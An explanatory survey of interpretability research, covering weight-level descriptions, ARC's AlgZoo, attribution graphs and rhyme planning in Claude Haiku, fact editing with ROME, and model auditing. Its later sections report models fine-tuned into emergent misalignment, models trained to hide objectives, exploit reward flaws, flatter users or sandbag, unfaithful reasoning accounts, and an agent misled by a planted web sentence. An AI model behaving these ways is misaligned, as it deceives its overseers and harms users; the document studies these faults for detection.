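Circuits explain what some weights do in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for descriptions of weights that hold across all the text a model was built for. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of two sparse and two dense models. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters.

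To score a guess, they ablated the weight everywhere except where the function said it mattered. Recovery is the share of the damage that this avoids. They also did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the function said it didn't matter, and called that share the inverse. The score is

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

If recovery is 90 per cent and the inverse is 20 per cent, the score is 0.8. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and the function applies to no more than half of the text. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current token is `import` or `from`, with a recovery of 100 per cent and an inverse of 0.

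| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass reliably on ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the safest to rely on. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which doesn't match any column. Using a different language model to write the functions changed some rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models stayed in the same order. The difference between sparse and dense models also held among weights with similar effects, but the dense models had very few weights that mattered much on their own. The dense models' low scores may therefore mean that single weights are the wrong unit for explaining them.

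Passing this test shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes. The functions mostly check one token or its immediate neighbours, so they can't easily express a condition such as being inside an open string. They can still add detail to an explanation. For example, one neuron in the sparse code model responds to numbers, and separate descriptions of its nine input weights suggest that different weights handle numbers with one, two or three digits. But even in the best model, about 85 per cent of the sampled weights have no description that reliably passes.

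### AlgZoo

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with only 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of hidden units after each.

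| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? | Accuracy of a version built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Yes | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No | 99%, using more hidden units |

ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on examples. The more practical of its two tests is whether the estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The stricter test, called surprise accounting, adds up the coincidences the explanation relies on and anything about the accuracy it leaves unexplained. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the amount of selection training needed to find the network.

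The 10-parameter network shows how this works. With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. In ARC's hand-built version, the two hidden units finish as

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$$

Given 3 and then 5, the first unit is 2 and the second is 0, so the network answers that the first number is smaller. The trained network does something similar with less tidy weights. Its preference between the two answers is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, and the values of *a*₀ and *a*₁ depend on which of six regions the input is in. In four regions, it is enough for the right one of them to be larger. In the other two, they have to be almost equal, and they agree to about 1 part in 2,048. The remaining mismatch causes errors on a fraction of inputs equal to

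$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

which is very close to the measured error rate. Random sampling would need tens of thousands of examples to get as close.

ARC adds up the surprise by counting one bit for each yes-or-no fact that could have gone either way. The signs and rough sizes of the weights contribute 14 bits, and the comparisons in the first four regions contribute 4. Two near-equalities of 1 part in 2¹¹ add 11 bits each, for a total of 40. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the selection done by training. The method also penalises explanations that merely list what happens in every case, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation.

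For the 32-parameter network, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to keep the list short, and its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. With 432 parameters, the list is too long even with symmetries, so ARC looked for features in the 16 hidden units and explained five of them. For example, after the network reads 3, 8 and 5, one unit holds approximately 8, the largest number before the latest. Another holds approximately 3, the gap between the overall maximum and the latest number. A third holds approximately 0, the same gap when the 8 is left out, which shows that 5 is the next largest.

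ARC used this idea to build a network by hand, but it couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one. The other 11 units have denser connections, and small errors in the approximations add up. ARC therefore has a good idea of how a network could do the task, but only a partial account of how the trained network does it.

How hard a network is to explain depends on more than its number of parameters. Each neuron in the S5 networks has 360 numbers, one for every permutation in each of its three roles, so two neurons have more parameters than ARC's whole 432-parameter network. But permutations have a symmetry that let researchers calculate the margin for one input and apply it to all the others. The task of finding the second-largest number has less symmetry to use.

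### Estimates without examples

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Some researchers have since described more of the network's units, partly by observing how those units respond to chosen inputs. ARC wants researchers to deduce the same facts from the weights.

ARC's progress on such estimates has mostly been on different networks. Before AlgZoo, ARC's *Competing with sampling* had discussed trained two-layer networks as well as random ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* has since given a method for networks with random weights. It follows an approximate distribution of activations through the layers, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.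 For rare events, with about the computation needed for *N* samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30 per cent. Sampling with the same computation would almost always find no such events.

Rare events matter for the scheming example because a model might behave badly only in situations that no test includes. ARC hopes that estimates of this kind could eventually reveal the problem from the weights, even if the model behaves well on every training input. But the current method relies on the activations being close to a bell-shaped distribution, and it ignores departures from that distribution that training can create. ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. It has started a public contest to improve these estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes planned for the later rounds, but the contest also uses random networks.

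An estimate could also succeed without giving anyone debugger-level understanding. ARC wants an algorithm to do most of the analysis, and calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. A developer might learn from an estimate that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something dangerous, but still need a separate explanation of why.

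## What stands in the way in large models?

ARC could explain only part of a network with 432 parameters, and the language models people use have billions. Researchers train a second set of units to imitate parts of such a model, rather than trying to read it one weight at a time. They hope the new units will be easier to understand, and they study how these units affect each other.

### A readable stand-in

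The simplest imitation is a sparse autoencoder. It represents the activations at one point in a model with a much larger set of units, then reconstructs the activations from those units. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many units at once, so only a few are active on any token. Ideally, each unit corresponds to one feature, even if the model stores its features in overlapping directions.

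A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present, but the model's own neurons still do the work of turning one feature into the next. A transcoder, like the one that Paulo and Belrose tried to describe in English, imitates that work too. It receives an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP and every later one:

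$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here *x* is the residual stream at layer *ℓ*, *a* holds the features' activations, and *ŷ* is the imitation of the MLP's output. Training finds the matrices *W*, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero.

Replacing a model's MLPs with the features gives a replacement model. In a small 18-layer transformer, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement by reusing the attention patterns and rescaling from the original model's run, and by adding a fixed error term wherever the features' output differs from the MLPs'. The corrected version is built to give exactly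 the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

When attention and rescaling are held fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by a weight. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 2. In an attribution graph, these contributions are arrows between tokens, features, error terms and possible outputs.

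Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have worked out that the state is Texas and recalled its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features instead, it answered "Sacramento", so the route through the state exists in Haiku as well as in the stand-in.

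### Does Claude plan its rhymes?

Language models output one token at a time, so a model writing a couplet could wait until the end of the line to choose a rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls this improvising. A model that plans chooses the last word first and then picks earlier words that lead up to it, though both processes could produce the same poem.

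Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had set out to show that the model didn't plan. But the graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. There, before the model had written any of the second line, the sound of "grab it" activated features for that rhyme, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

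The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested the idea by changing activations in Haiku itself:

| Change | Prediction if it plans | Prediction if it improvises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" at the newline | A new last word, and a line that leads up to it | The middle of the line stays the same | "His hunger was a powerful habit" |
| Inject "rabbit" or "green" at the newline, in 25 poems | The line leads up to the injected word | The injected word is no more likely to come last | The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases |
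| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" and inject "green", at one token at a time | The newline matters most | The tokens just before the rhyme matter most | Only the newline had an effect |

The change in the middle of the line is better evidence of planning than the new last word. The last word alone wouldn't establish planning, because a model that improvises could also store the rhyme sound at the newline and use it six words later. But the middle of its line wouldn't depend on an ending it hadn't selected yet. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison from the line.

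The 70 per cent figure measures how often Haiku could use a word injected at the newline, not how often it puts one there itself. An injected word might work through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppressing "rabbit" is less open to that objection, because the feature was already active. The scoring may also have been lenient, since one of the successes shown for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku improvised the other poems, or it planned them too and the transcoder had no features for the planned words. Planning is clearly the better explanation for the carrot poem, but nobody knows how often Haiku plans.

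### The same question in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. They have tried similar experiments on open models, with conflicting results.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without using transcoders. They took, for example, the average activation for first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to a single token in a new poem. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. Steering could also change the middle of the line. Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words like "light". Maar and colleagues conclude that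 planning is universal and starts at about 1 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to output a particular word or concept and to write earlier context that suits that word or concept. They found such planning over very short distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose features they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it should. Setting its "accountant" features to zero made it worse at this. In couplets, the models often represented a rhyme in advance, but that representation had little effect on the words before the rhyme.

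Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, came closest to repeating the original interventions, on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering at the newline had no effect on the rhyme. When a model had a whole line still to write, the injected word instead became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. Jacopin found his features by looking for ones that directly promote a rhyming word, so he could have missed features that represent a plan. He therefore ran another test without a transcoder, replacing the newline's entire residual stream, at every layer, with activations from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. He calls this a limit on how far the original result extends, and doesn't claim to have refuted it.

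Part of the conflict comes from where each team intervened. Maar and colleagues steered at either the newline or the last word of the first line, whichever worked better, and they report that the last word worked consistently. But a model that improvises by looking up that word when it produces the rhyme would also respond to a change there. Jacopin changed only the newline, so his models could still read the original last word. Both results fit a small model that stores the rhyme at the last word and retrieves it later. In Maar's experiments, however, steering also changed the middle of the generated line, which is harder to explain without some planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes positions where a probe can read the coming rhyme from positions where replacing the activations changes that rhyme. Only the second kind of result is evidence that the model uses what is stored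 there.

### What the graphs leave out

The carrot poem was one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

One reason is that the stand-in is inaccurate. Haiku's 30-million-feature transcoder has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. Whatever it misses enters the graph as an error node, which affects other nodes but has no explanation. In one sample graph from a 10-million-feature transcoder, 39 per cent of the influence on the output started at error nodes. The problem is worse on strange inputs. When the researchers asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, it refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. A developer looking for scheming would be especially interested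 in such unusual inputs.

Even where the transcoder reproduces the activations, it may compute them in different steps. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The differences grew from layer to layer, so an arrow that spans many layers is less trustworthy than one that spans a few.

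The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting step, in which an induction head finds the earlier name because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, when Haiku picked option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer to the letter B in the question, not to anything about 1945. Ameisen and colleagues had to look separately for features that mark a correct answer, and found three.

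Attention depends on pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. On average, about 235 of Haiku's transcoder features are active on each token. Two tokens could therefore involve about 55,000 feature pairs, not counting the rest of the prompt or the different heads.

A graph also normally shows only active features, but a behaviour may depend on an inactive one. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher must know that these features would otherwise have been active. The team found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with ones about an invented "Michael Batkin". As with the paired prompts used for patching, this works if the researcher already suspects what to vary.

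### One prompt and one dictionary

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and labelled 27 features as shared between the languages. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. The general explanation, that Haiku combines the idea of an opposite with the idea of size, may hold for all three prompts, but the list of features that carry it out differs between them.

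The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle researchers could use them to draw a general map. They did this for addition, where they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Elsewhere, they found most of the connections hard to interpret. Many of these connections are between features that are seldom active together, and so have little effect in practice.

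The features depend on the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had narrower features. A specific feature can also take over cases from a general one, leaving the general one to cover something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Using a larger transcoder to reduce the error therefore gives a more fragmented description of the same model.

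The researchers deal with this by grouping related features by hand, such as the "Texas" group in the Dallas graph. Grouping makes graphs readable, but it can hide the difference between two explanations. If one feature in the group represents the state and another represents its laws, an experiment that suppresses both can't show which one caused the effect.

These gaps make a clean result weaker evidence that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their current methods found nothing wrong with a model, a developer should be only slightly less suspicious of it, because the methods could easily have missed a problem.

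### Too much to read

Before simplification, the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Researchers prune it by keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output, but a smaller graph explains less. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
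| 27 | 0.58 |

The score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from nodes still in the graph. An acronym is an easy case. Pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and the diagrams researchers publish are simpler than these graphs. Lindsey and colleagues think only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe most of Haiku's mechanisms faithfully.

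Training a model to have fewer connections would help, but these weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have also found it hard to keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

Long reasoning adds to the work of reading circuits. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, while newer models wrote thousands of words of reasoning before they answered. Each graph covers a single output token. At three hours per graph, tracing all of 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Researchers wouldn't need to trace every token, but they would have to decide which ones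 matter.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a file because of a sentence it read on a web page thousands of steps earlier. The graph for the delete command might lead back only to a note the agent wrote to itself, because the graph treats all earlier text as given. The researcher would need another graph to find out why the agent wrote the note, and perhaps several more to reach the web page.

The agent's written reasoning may not record what happened, although reading it would be quicker. Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the answer and separately working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it instead described the school method of carrying the one. When given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, Claude sometimes wrote steps that worked backwards from the hint.

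Zeller's method of cutting down a failing input may be more practical here than a graph. A researcher could remove the suspicious sentence, restart the agent from that point, and see how often it still deletes the file. This would take many runs because the agent may act differently each time. The test could show that the sentence was a cause, but not how the model used it.

### Splitting up the weights

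Another approach is to break up the model's own weights instead of training new units to imitate its activations. The resulting pieces are parts of the model itself and stay the same from prompt to prompt. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues developed several such methods in 2025 and 2026. The latest, VPD, learns a set of components for a weight matrix and a selector that determines which components are needed for a given input.

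Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid that training. They approximate a weight matrix *W* by the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, that consist mostly of zeros:

$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i \big(h\,A_{:,i}\big)\,B_{i,:}$$

Here *h* is the layer's input. Each term in the sum is a unit that reads a few entries of *h*, combines them into one number, and writes it to a few entries of the output. A researcher can ablate one unit without changing the others. The method limits the number of nonzero entries in *A* and *B* and looks for the values that give the smallest average error on activations from real text, so it doesn't sacrifice accuracy on those activations to fit inputs the model never receives.

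Yan and colleagues compared their method with transcoders and a version of VPD on tasks such as choosing the indirect object. They matched the methods on how well the altered model predicted text. Their method needed less than 1 per cent as much data, and its circuits generally needed fewer connections to pass the same tests of sufficiency and necessity.

In Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model they tried, they replaced only one matrix. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 small, where they had to retrain the nonzero values because the errors accumulated. Their ablations used averages over each task's own examples, which is an easier test than using averages over ordinary code, as Gao and colleagues did.

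A more basic problem is that many pairs of matrices have nearly the same product, so two decompositions could split a computation into different units and predict text equally well. This is the problem of identifiability again. Fewer connections are a reason to prefer one decomposition, but they don't show that the model's computation is divided into those units. Researchers would still have to work out what each unit does.

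### Letting AI systems propose and test explanations

Because human effort is scarce, researchers already use language models to label features. The labels are often wrong in ways that a short experiment would reveal. One feature in Haiku represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which usually leads to a 5. Ameisen and colleagues looked at examples of text that activated it and decided that it represented any sum ending in 5. Testing the feature on 7 + 8 would show which label is right, because that sum also ends in 5 but involves neither a 6 nor a 9. They could catch the mistake by checking every sum, but there is no complete list of cases to check for the dozens of features related to refusing a request.

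An AI agent could run such checks itself. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's system for describing single weights is a small version of this. A larger version would find and run swaps that can tell apart two explanations of a whole behaviour. Running the experiments may be the easy part, since Jacopin tried more than a thousand combinations of model, position and strength on a single consumer graphics card.

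When searches are easy to run, they also produce impressive results by chance. Ameisen and colleagues typically try an intervention at several layers and use the one with the largest effect, and an agent could search far more widely. Random controls like Jacopin's give a baseline for such results. He injected randomly chosen features as well as rhyme features, and most of the random ones also had their largest effect at the final token, so the position of the effect revealed very little about rhyming. The size of the effect was more informative. In two cases, the rhyme feature made its word at least a hundred times more likely than any random feature made its own. In a third, the difference was only fourfold, and he didn't count it as evidence.

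An agent also has to think of the right explanation. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be the hardest step in many cases, and to get harder as models become more capable. They first guessed that the model improvised the couplet. An agent that carefully tested two versions of that guess would have chosen the better one and missed that the model had planned the rhyme.

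## Has looking inside a model helped to diagnose or repair real faults?

A programmer can fix one line of a compiler without understanding the rest of it. A partial explanation of a large model could likewise be useful if it showed what to change when the model goes wrong. A wrong or outdated fact is a simple fault to start with, because researchers know exactly what the repair should achieve.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

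Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a kind of activation patching that uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record its activations.
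2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one activation from the clean run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one layer's residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where the MLPs contributed far more than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs retrieve stored information about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

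They tested the idea by editing the weights of one MLP layer with a method called ROME. It treats a weight matrix *W* as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key represents the subject, and the value represents what the model recalls about it. To store a new value *v*\* under the key *k*\*, ROME changes the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

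Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. *C* summarises the keys that the layer receives from ordinary text, and including it limits how much the edit disturbs other memories.

Editing with ROME could make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. In a test on 7,500 false facts, the edited model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. The edits were not meant to change answers about similar subjects. For these, the correct answer had the higher probability in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. When Meng and colleagues instead fine-tuned one layer, training it further on the new fact, that figure fell to 40.4 per cent.

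Edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where tracing had also found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

The match was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and found that many seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and a related method normally edit. If a fact's location matters for editing, an edit at a given layer should work best on facts traced to that layer.

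They measured the success of an edit as the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raised *p* from 0.02 to 0.51 would score 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5.

At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits to that layer worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing had located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

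ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. Most of the variation probably came from that one layer. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, where success varied more. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation. It was most informative when they edited the model's response to the same noisy input that tracing uses, an edit with little practical value.

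Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, but they treat where to intervene as a separate question. An edit at one layer may override whatever the other layers supply. Meng and colleagues had suggested that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, an edit could succeed in a layer that had never stored the original fact.

### What later work found

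Researchers often cite a successful edit as evidence that they have found the part of a model responsible for a behavior. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a counterexample. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca, then changed those heads' activations to make the model's answers more truthful. The same method did much less at randomly chosen heads, which seemed to show that the probe-selected heads were special. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits each worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

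Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact, depending on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 of GPT-2 XL with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. They report only a few hand-picked examples, so it isn't clear how common this is.

The relation between tracing and editing may also depend on the model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In one, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked over a much wider range of layers. These are averages over many facts, so even the 0.98 doesn't contradict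 the result for individual facts in GPT-J. Park and Jo chose where to edit by trying each range of layers.

An edit can also succeed without changing the mechanism that caused the error. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany instead of South Africa, then translated the activations at each layer into the words those activations favoured. Words linked to South Africa first appeared among the ten most likely at layer 39 in the original model, whereas "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24 in the edited one. The new answer seems to have reached the output by a different route, like the students' fixes to the Tetris game that removed the symptom but left the mistake in the code.

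Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, present the best case that understanding the mechanism helps. They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change which sport each model associates with certain athletes. They distinguish the layers that look up an athlete's sport from the later parts that turn it into an answer. Editing the later parts might change the usual answer but leave the old information available to other parts of the model. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read the sport and picked the layers where it rapidly became easier to read.

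They gave the edited models two tests that might show whether an original answer had only been overridden. In one, they asked about the sport in a multiple-choice question instead of the original format. In the other, they retrained the model on the original answers for half of the athletes and checked whether the original answers for the other half came back. Edits to the lookup layers held up better than edits elsewhere. Edits guided by causal tracing, or by other methods based only on the output, often did no better than updating the whole model. A developer who only needs to change the answer to one prompt can therefore edit many different places in the model, but the choice of place matters more if the old answer must not return.

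### A persona behind misaligned answers

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, can lead it to give malicious answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

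The outputs show that the fault has spread, but not why. The model might have learned many separate bad habits, or the training might have strengthened something general that it already had. To find out, the team compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o, using part of the text from its original training.
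2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might elicit bad behaviour, and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
3. They added each of these features to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly caused misaligned answers without making too many answers incoherent.
4. They subtracted the same features in the misaligned models and checked whether the behaviour improved.
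5. They read the texts that most strongly activated each feature to work out what it represents.

The feature with the strongest effect represents what the researchers call a toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, whatever subject the bad examples covered. This favours the explanation that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned from its original training text.

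Success at steering is weak evidence on its own, because the team selected these ten features for how well they steer the model, and Wang and Veitch's experiment shows that an edit in an unrelated place can easily change a broad behaviour. One feature's success across models trained on different subjects is more convincing, as is the fact that its rise in activity could distinguish the misaligned models from the others. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the test on it, but *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes similar steering experiments on open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

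The team also rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for giving bad answers. Its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona, so someone who read it could have guessed the same explanation without a sparse autoencoder. Looking inside GPT-4o let the team test that explanation by changing the suspected cause and observing the answers.

The repair didn't require the explanation either, since fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely. The feature was more useful as a warning, because its activity sometimes showed earlier than the team's test questions that a training procedure was causing misalignment. Wang and colleagues propose using such checks for early warning. However, a developer would first have to know which feature to watch, and the team found this one by studying models that were already misbehaving.

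### Searching for a hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other people who don't know what it is try to find it. As in the experiments on the old processor, the answer is known, so the methods can be checked against it. Marks and colleagues ran a game in 2025 in which the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training awarded points, and three of the four teams found the objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) mention this result in *AuditBench*, along with another game from 2025 in which questioning the models was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately performed below their ability.

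A game with one model and four teams gives little evidence about which tools helped, and the players can't repeat it once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the players with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

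The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
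| A helper that writes varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversations from an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation can work because training it not to confess mostly affects what it says as an assistant.

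The five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent when models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They made little difference when models had learned from example conversations. With the stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

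In this easier setting, an internal tool helped the agent discover that a model opposed the regulation of AI. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because active features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about specific policies. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that used only inputs and outputs. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover this, but a tool that generated user messages did, because the messages repeatedly mentioned Anthropic.

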